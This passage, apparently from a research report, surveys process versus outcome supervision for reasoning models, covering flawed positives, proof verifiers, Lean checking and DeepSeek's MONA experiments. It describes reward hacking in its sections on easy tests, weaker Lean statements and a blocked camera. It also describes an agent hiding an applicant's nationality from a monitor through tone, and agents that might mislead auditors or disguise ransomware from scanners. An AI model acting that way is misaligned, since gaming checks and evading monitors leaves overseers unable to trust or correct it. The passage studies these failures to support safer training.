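The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a smaller gap. It estimates that process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples than outcome supervision for a chain of 20 steps, and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps, but only if the chain meets a condition the thesis calls non-redundancy. Where nobody can verify that condition, it treats the two kinds of supervision as equally efficient.

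R1's success is consistent with these limits, which describe hard cases, such as a task with a one-in-a-million chance of success. R1-Zero started with a 15.6% chance of solving an AIME problem, and it could go back and correct an early mistake, which a chip factory often cannot do.

Emadi's analysis also shows a problem with rewarding the proportion of valid steps. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time will average 99 valid steps out of 100, but only 37% of its 100-step solutions will be valid throughout. The reward would therefore give nearly full marks to many solutions that fail.

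### When outcome training teaches step checking

Rewarding a judging model only for predicting whether an answer is right can also teach it to check steps, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* explains when this should happen. The judge has no answer key, and the paper proves a minimum for how much its written thoughts must reveal about which steps are valid:

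information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty that remains once the validity of every step is known

Suppose the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The judge's 10% error rate accounts for 0.47 bits, and perhaps 0.1 bits would remain even if the valid steps were known. Subtracting both from 0.9 shows that the judge's thoughts must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

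The guarantee weakens if the judge can guess the outcome at a glance, if training fails to make its verdicts accurate, or if the validity of the steps is only weakly related to the outcome. A weak model may also fail to put useful checks into words. Flawed positives fall under the third condition, because they make an invalid step weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

The experiments fit this account. Training on only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding errors in maths from 60.3 to 85.2. In tasks where a model acts over several turns, such as using tools, steps are less closely tied to success, and the same training raised accuracy at finding the first mistake only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

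Unlike a judge, a solver is rewarded for producing the right answer, which it can sometimes do by guessing.

### Flawed positives during training

Ding and colleagues, at Soochow University and ByteDance, measured how often language models earn rewards for faulty reasoning. They collected solutions with correct final answers from three models and had another model, Qwen3-32B, check them for invalid steps. Qwen3-32B found at least one invalid step in 20% to 40% of the solutions. Often, the model had guessed the answer or skipped an essential part of the argument.

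Flawed positives were most common on problems that a model rarely solved, but better accuracy did not reduce their share of correct answers. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily while flawed positives remained about 30% of its correct answers. If accuracy doubles from 30% to 60% and that share stays the same, flawed positives grow from 9% to 18% of all attempts.

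The researchers then tried giving flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up well ahead on AIME 2024. They argue that flawed positives help early on, when the model has few sound solutions to learn from and a lucky shortcut at least points towards the answer, but later compete with sound solutions and reinforce faulty reasoning.

### Training a detector

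Using Qwen3-32B to check every solution during training would have been too slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller detector with 4 billion parameters. Before this training, the smaller model caught 98% of flawed positives on a test drawn from ProcessBench, but 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Models like this often flagged solutions for trivial reasons, such as an unsimplified fraction.

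The detector's training data came from Qwen3-32B, which marked the first error in solutions with right answers. Ding and colleagues had it check each solution three times and kept only those where all three checks agreed. The detector earned +1 for a correct verdict on whether a solution was flawed and −1 for an incorrect one. If it correctly called a solution flawed, it lost part of the reward for pointing to the wrong place:

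penalty = distance from the labelled error, in steps ÷ total number of steps

In a ten-step solution with an error at step four, a detector that points to step seven earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. This scoring discourages the detector from correctly guessing "flawed" without finding the mistake.

After training, the detector caught 91% of flawed positives, and only 12.5% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Its combined score was 89.4, slightly above the 87.8 scored by Qwen3-32B, the model that supplied its labels.

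### A penalty that changes with the group

The solver then trained with rewards of +1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the effect of a 0 depends on the other solutions' rewards.

A group of eight solutions might contain three that are sound, two that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and three with wrong answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, the first five earn +1 and the other three earn −1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.968, so the sound and flawed solutions all have an advantage of +0.775. With the penalty, the flawed solutions earn 0 and the mean is also 0. Their advantage is therefore 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages them.

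| Sound, flawed, wrong | Flawed, answer-only reward | Flawed, with penalty | Sound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | +1.291 | +0.707 | +2.121 |
| 3, 2, 3 | +0.775 | 0 | +1.155 |
| 5, 2, 1 | +0.378 | −0.707 | +0.707 |

With five sound solutions and one wrong, the mean reward is 0.5 and the flawed solutions' advantage is −0.707, so training makes them less likely. Training begins to discourage flawed solutions when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, because the group's mean reward then rises above 0. Ding and colleagues describe this as a shift between an early and a late stage of training, but the advantage is calculated separately for each problem, so a flawed solution to a very hard problem can still have a positive advantage late in training.

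They also argue that the penalty makes updates smaller once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, because the standard deviation is then larger than under the answer-only reward. But this argument omits the change in the mean. In the group with five sound solutions and one wrong, a sound solution's advantage rises from +0.378 to +0.707, so its update is larger.

A reward of 0 is not necessarily the best choice for a flawed positive. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 with no penalty, 36.8 with a reward of 0, and 39.6 with a harsher setting. Under the harsher setting, training starts to discourage flawed positives once there are half as many sound solutions as wrong ones. The paper's formula gives a reward of −1/3 for this setting, but its list of settings gives −1/3 as the size of the penalty. This seems to be a slip, since a negative penalty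 would be a bonus.

### Better answers and fewer flaws

Ding and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. Qwen3-32B estimated the flawed share of its right answers on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Right answers, no penalty | Right answers, penalty | Flawed share, no penalty | Flawed share, penalty |
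|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Accuracy also rose on two other maths tests, and on a programming test it rose from 28.6% to 33.6%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gains there amount to about one more problem solved. But the model with the penalty scored higher at nearly every point where the researchers tested it. Training took less than 20% longer.

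The penalty improved reasoning much less on the multiple-choice questions. A solver can pick the right option without a full argument, and the detector's training data consisted of maths problems.

A larger doubt is that Qwen3-32B did most of the labelling. It was used to estimate how common flawed positives were, to label the detector's training data and to measure the final improvement. If it misses a type of error, the detector will probably learn to miss it too, the solver will keep making it, and the final measurement will not count it. The detector's score on ProcessBench is independent evidence, because people labelled those solutions. Ding and colleagues also read 60 right-answer solutions from each version of the large model. They found flaws in 15 without the penalty and 9 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25).

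The definition of a flaw also matters. Ding and colleagues suggest that relying on lengthy self-correction can be a kind of flawed positive, whereas DeepSeek had welcomed self-correction in R1-Zero. Ding and colleagues' solver produced shorter solutions as training went on, which they attribute to less self-correction. Shorter solutions use less computing power, but self-correction is useful on problems a solver cannot get right the first time.

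This use of a detector is probably safer than rewarding a solver for the proportion of its steps that are valid. A wrong answer always gets −1, and a right answer that fools the detector gets only +1, as it would under ordinary outcome supervision. The solver could still learn to hide its flaws from the detector, but it could not make up for wrong answers with steps that look good.

### Four horses, one of them imaginary

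A model can also reach the right answer after misreading a picture. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to count the horses in a photograph of a field. It correctly answered four, but its reasoning trace missed a light-coloured pony on the far left and included a nonexistent pink horse, partly hidden by a fence, in the lower right corner. The two mistakes cancelled out, so checking only the final answer would have rewarded both.

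Lu and colleagues found that such cases were common when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can read images. The model attempted each of 29,000 training questions eight times. They identified 20,600 responses with the right answer but faulty reasoning, about 9% of all responses and, by their figures, roughly 16% of those with right answers. People read 1,000 of the responses that two judging models had classed as faulty in this way and confirmed an error in 95.8%.

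To address this, the researchers gave the judging model a full reference solution instead of just the answer. On a collection of 30,000 faulty responses, a 32-billion-parameter judge rejected 50% when it had only the right answer and 82% when it had a full solution. A judge seven times larger did little better, at 55% and 82%. However, the collection contained only responses that a judge with a full solution had already rejected, so the comparison favours full solutions and does not measure how many faulty responses such a judge misses.

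The effect on training is better evidence. When Lu and colleagues gave the judge only final answers, the trained model's average score on eight tests fell from 66.7 to 64.7. In another experiment, they trained models to copy sets of solutions with different proportions of flawed positives. Raising the proportion from zero to 30% lowered the score on a visual maths test from 63.1 to 61.3, but made almost no difference on a test of high-resolution images. Lu and colleagues suggest that the damage may not show up on some tests because they, too, are scored only on the final answer.

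## Provers graded on the whole proof

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because programs cannot easily check them. A test in spring 2025 suggested that skill at problems with checkable answers did not carry over to proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs. Students qualify for it partly through the AIME, where only the final answer counts.

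Each model attempted every problem four times. Four experts with experience of olympiad teams or their selection rounds marked the solutions, with two working independently on each problem. They gave up to 7 points per problem, including partial credit, for a maximum of 42. R1 averaged 2.0 points, or under 5%, although it had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. Six other models also scored below 5%, and the seven together produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts.

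People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct, apart from two attempts by OpenAI's o3. The experts also noticed errors that would do little harm on a test of final answers. Models checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern continued, which often gives the right number but does not prove the result. One model, QwQ, correctly found that every even number met a problem's condition, then boxed only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that check for a boxed answer, though they did not compare versions of a model trained with and without such methods.

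They also asked three models to do the marking, and gave them a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking. The table shows the marks from two of the models.

| Solver | Experts' marks | o4-mini's marks | o3-mini's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
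| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Training a solver on o3-mini's marks would have given it high rewards for bad proofs. The marks from OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the experts', but across all 11 solvers it overmarked OpenAI's models by an average of 8.5 points and other companies' models by 2.8.

The low scores did not last. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that Google's Deep Think was solving USAMO problems by May 2025. A version of it reached the gold-medal standard at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Three models marked those solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. On two problems, the reviewers assumed that the three models had together found every error, so a few errors may have gone unnoticed.

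### A grader, and a check on the grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published by DeepSeek in November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues describe a way to train a model on proofs. They first trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs without seeing a correct solution. To train it, they collected 17,503 proof problems from an olympiad website, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0.

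The verifier lists the faults it finds and then predicts the score. Its reward was:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|)

Format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it does not.

This reward does not depend on whether the faults are real, so it allows the grader's equivalent of a flawed positive. If a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero, a verifier that misses the division but objects to a valid step and predicts 0 still earns the full reward.

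Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses, and used these scores to train a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the predicted score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, which amounts to process supervision for the verifier. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predicted scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so some of it could reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

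### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

The next step was to train a prover. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the prover for its assessment as well as its proof:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

self-assessment = (1 − |prover's own score − proof score|) × quality of its analysis

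The verifier supplies the proof score, and meta-verification supplies the quality of the analysis. If the format is correct and the analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In practice, a prover that overlooks its own errors would probably lose marks for quality too, so the third reward would be lower than 0.50.

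The smaller term may matter most on hard problems. If all eight attempts at a proof fail, a reward for the proof alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from. With this formula, three attempts that accurately report their faults earn 0.24 each and five that claim success earn 0. Under the standard GRPO calculation, each of the three has an advantage of +1.29, so training makes accurate reports of failure more likely. This can improve the proofs only indirectly, because a prover that can find its own faults can try to fix them before it finishes.

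Unlike the Brier score for forecasters, the formula does not reward degrees of doubt. Suppose a prover's proofs of a certain type are perfect 60% of the time and worthless otherwise, and the prover cannot tell which are which. Claiming success every time earns 0.60 on average, while reporting failure every time earns at most 0.55. Training would therefore favour always claiming success, even though 40% of the claims would be false.

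### Proofs that pass 64 checks

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof several times and then checked whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, that score became the proof's label. A proof with no confirmed faults got a 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

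If each check has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent checks will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. Faults that the verifier never detects will still get through, and the prover could easily miss the same ones, because each round of training started it from a copy of the verifier.

For the hardest competition problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results.

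| Competition | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on one | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two scores reached the gold-medal standard. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof, unlike the models in *Proof or Bluff?*

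These results are strong evidence that a learned grader can be good enough to train a prover, at least if the grader is carefully checked. DeepSeek had abandoned process reward models for R1 partly because it expected solvers to exploit them. The new verifier gives one score to a whole proof, so nobody has to divide the proof into steps, but the score still depends on the reasoning. The competition results do not show how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because the final system also had a better verifier and used far more computation per problem.

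Proofs written in ordinary language remain difficult to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put deliberate errors into solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and tested 20 models as graders. Two human experts marked the 48 solutions with an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and none of the models agreed with the experts that closely. Agreement improved when a model argued for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judged the arguments. Human marking is also slow and unpleasant. Scientific American quotes the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, who helped run a test of AI on research problems, calling it "kind of a painful, thankless task".

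### When a computer checks every inference

A prover can avoid these arguments about grading by writing its proof in Lean, a programming language that can express mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether each inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Other programs can repeat the check, as de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Lean* (2026).

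A developer can use the verdict as a reward, with 1 for a proof that compiles and 0 for one that does not. The developer must also reject proofs that add their own axioms or use "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip part of a proof. This reward resembles outcome supervision because the whole attempt gets a single pass or fail, but it depends on the steps too, since every inference must be valid for the proof to pass. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but a model cannot justify that step in Lean.

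Petrov and colleagues point out that Lean is strict enough to reject an otherwise sound proof over a small slip. However, Lean also reports where the failure occurred, and researchers have used these error messages to guide models as they write. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

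Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog about how to interpret such proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A few lines of Lean seem to state this using the natural numbers, but in Lean these include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

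That false statement has no valid proof, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice something was wrong. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will compile. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. But a prover that writes its own formal statements and earns a reward whenever a proof compiles can easily hack the reward by stating something simpler.

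Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions for the "sporadic" groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, warns that people still need to check whether the Lean statements match those in the papers.

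### A valid proof that differs from the written one

Lean also does not check how a prover found its proof, or any explanation that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The written proof wrongly factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1. The chatbot returned Lean code that compiled, but the code used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the code had compiled might conclude that the written proof was sound.

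Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code requires five. They say the Lean check does not establish that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

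In training, a reward from Lean depends on the code, not the reasoning trace that came before it. If the trace contains a false argument that the model corrects in the code without saying so, the reward still reinforces the whole attempt. The theorem is true, but a person who reads the trace to learn the method could pick up the mistake.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous proof to come from this approach so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17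 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how it met four criteria that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
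2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The first criterion was unusually easy to meet because people had written the statement well before the proof existed, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so the prover could not choose an easier one. The fourth criterion guards against bugs in Lean itself, which had one earlier in 2026. A prover trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs could learn to exploit such a bug, but getting a false proof past several different checkers would be much harder.

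The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks that found no errors either. He also confirmed a version that Anthropic researchers and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines. Lean accepts both versions, although one is more than 200 times as long as the other, so its acceptance gives a prover no reason to prefer the clearer proof.

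Ordinary peer review could not have worked this fast. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page human proof of the same hypothesis that appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. One mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, readers using AI models had reported problems.

Understanding the new proof will take longer than checking it. Alpöge said written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, drafted with the help of several AI systems, had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement, but still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The Lean check also does not show how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. According to Torres, they worked on it for months, and Alpöge repeatedly guided the model. The final code does not record which of Alpöge's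 suggestions mattered or how many of Claude's ideas failed.

### Why few fields have such a checker

Mathematics suits this kind of checking because its claims have exact definitions and depend only on axioms and logic. Software is the next closest fit. De Moura describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean and proved that the new code is correct for every input. Someone still has to define "correct". A proof might establish that unpacking a compressed file always restores the original without showing that the program is fast enough to be useful.

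In most other fields, conclusions also depend on facts about the world. Someone could write the Davis-Besse operators' reasoning in Lean: the reactor is too full, injection adds water, and operators should not add water to a reactor that is too full, so they should cut the injection. The conclusion follows from the premises, so Lean would accept the proof even though the first premise was false.

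## Agents rewarded for plans an overseer approves

Lean can check an inference, but not whether a company should build a factory. Developers therefore need another source of reward when they train an agent, a model that acts by sending emails, running programs or spending money. They can wait to see what the agent's actions achieve, or have an overseer (a person or another model) judge each action before anyone knows the result.

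### The argument against rewarding results

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for judging decisions before their results are known in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which explains the approach of their research organisation, Ought. In one of their examples, a system advises a business on trades, hiring and new products. Developers could train it on the company's later returns, so that it learns to recommend decisions that look good in hindsight, or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools.

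The safety argument for rewarding approved plans starts from the fact that nobody can specify everything they want from a result. A company can measure profit, but not the side effects it would object to if it understood them. As systems become more capable, they find more ways during training to raise whatever the developers measure. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is easier than doing the job, training on results will eventually reinforce the corruption. A system rewarded for steps that people understand has less incentive to tamper, because tampering is not rewarded unless the overseer approves of it.

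Proponents also argue that results are sometimes unavailable. Nobody can train a model on the 30-year consequences of a policy without waiting 30 years. People already trust some work because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, although nobody had deployed a telescope like it before.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a whole system on results can almost always improve its score on any single measure, and that this approach had already won out in computer vision and language processing. They hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. A reader objected that whoever maintained the system would still face strong pressure to optimise it for results. The success of reasoning models trained mainly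 on final answers suggests the reader was right about the pressure.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* examines Holden Karnofsky's later version of the idea, in which the AI thinks in a sealed environment and then proposes an action. People audit some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. The consequences of an action never affect the training.

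Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's scheme would solve one problem. Under ordinary training, an AI might gain a little money or influence unnoticed, score better as a result, and gradually become bolder. The scheme never rewards the AI for such gains. It would still train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, and even to mislead the auditors. Karnofsky thinks this habit is unlikely to lead to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively accepts this.

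His first objection is that a series of readable proposals can come from unreadable thinking. An AI might think for five hours, out of sight, before proposing a single email. It would benefit from predicting the consequences of its proposals, since the auditors care about them, and it might develop goals about those consequences. The audits would reinforce these goals as long as they led to proposals the auditors liked. Rewarding the AI one step at a time therefore does not guarantee that it will care only about the current step.

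Byrnes feels more strongly about the loss of capability. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Byrnes argues that because the AI is trying only to pass the audit, the auditor must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones. At the extreme, the auditor would have to redo much of the project.

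Gathering information is especially hard to audit. If the AI asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the auditor cannot see whether it is unsure. Byrnes concludes that rewarding an AI for approved plans could limit its capability so much that it would achieve nothing significant. He limits this conclusion to future AIs that learn somewhat as a human brain does during a lifetime, and says it may not apply to language models.

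### The MONA rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training rule and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in situation s that leads to the highest total reward, including all later rewards:

r(now) + γ × r(next step) + γ² × r(the step after) + …

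Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA sets it to zero and adds a forecast:

r(MONA) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for the action. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only because the overseer can see in advance that a step is useful. Later outcomes do not change the reward for that step.

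The rule targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current situation and reward. The current reward still includes the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent can gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

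### Tests that are too easy to fail

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but ignored how well they covered the problem. The program earned up to 1 point, depending on how many of the tests it passed.

Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers. The agent could write varied tests, such as 7 (prime) and 9 (not prime), or it could use ten primes. Every test in the second set is correct, but a program that calls every number prime will pass them all. If the agent's honest program passes seven of the ten varied tests, the rewards are:

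| | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests, honest program | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Ten primes, program that always answers "prime" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total reward, so it makes easy tests more likely. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 1.0 whether or not they are easy, so training does not favour easy ones.

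Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. Ordinary training produced simple tests and a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests, where the MONA models did better. Both kinds of model tried writing simple tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected what the model tried during training, so the experiment may not show how often such tricks would arise in normal use. MONA also does not prevent a simpler trick. Once the tests exist, the agent can write a program that just lists the expected answers, which takes only one step.

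### Hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

Another experiment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning from a monitor. The same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did.

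After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the agent described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the agent warned of an extremely low margin.

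Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The change made no difference to the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without that information. The ordinary agent was better at predicting the "correct" decision, and the only thing unacceptable about it was that it used nationality to do so.

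The monitor may not have caused the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it. They think the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which affected what it tried during training.

The last experiment used a simple agent, not a language model, on a grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for every move. A camera ended the task when it detected a block entering the hole, so the intended score was just under 1. The agent could earn nearly 2 points by first pushing a block in front of the camera and then getting both blocks into the hole. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

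The researchers also varied the quality of the overseer's forecasts in the grid. With worse forecasts, the MONA agent completed the task less reliably. Counting rewards from the next few steps, but not from the whole task, restored good performance without any tampering, even when the forecasts were very noisy. In a real task, though, developers would have to guess how many steps are safe.

These experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards can prevent multi-step tricks. They provide less evidence about overseers' foresight, because no overseer had to judge an unfamiliar plan. In the two experiments with language models, the "approval" was a score for correct tests or a penalty for mentioning nationality. In the grid experiment, the best forecasts came from a strategy that already did what the researchers wanted.

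### Keeping results out of the approval

An agent can still learn unwanted behavior if the overseer bases approval on trying an action out and seeing where it leads. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan applications. Instead of asking a model to judge each summary, they gave the summary to a fixed copy of the decision maker and scored it by the resulting loan decision. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the fixed copy responded to it.

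Methods that score a step by sampling continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does, also reinforce steps that exploit a flaw in the measure of results. This flaw may be small in mathematics with a reliable answer key. MONA is meant for tasks where it could be large, and the overseer must then approve plans based on whether they seem good.

More capable forecasters do not necessarily avoid the problem. An overseer might set up a prediction market where traders bet on how well each action will turn out. If the traders noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. To avoid this, the traders would have to bet on whether people would be happy with the result if they understood it, and that bet is harder to settle.

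### What an overseer cannot foresee

Farquhar and colleagues accept part of Byrnes's criticism. Both cite move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably never have taught it. Missing the move would have had no benefit, because winning at Go is perfectly defined. But when the measure of success is flawed, a move that nobody understands may instead be exploiting the flaw.

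Their paper partly answers the rest of the criticism. An overseer need not be able to produce a plan to judge it, since judging is usually easier. The agent can explain its proposal first, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead. For training, the overseer can also be slow and expensive, even a whole research team.

The test-writing experiment also counts against the strongest form of Byrnes's argument, at least for language models. The overseer paid no attention to coverage and could not have picked the best set of tests from a thousand correct ones, but the MONA models still wrote better programs. They presumably knew a lot about testing before this training, so the overseer did not have to teach it. However, the experiment had only two steps, which is very different from making an aeroplane, and the auditor's lack of context would matter more with every step.

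Farquhar and colleagues suggest closer monitoring for current systems, rather than MONA. They warn against using the monitor to reward the agent, because the agent might learn to evade it. For example, if an agent trained to make money started sending ransomware, a scanner might catch it. Training the agent to avoid setting off the scanner could teach it to compress the malicious code. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

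### Showing raters the consequences

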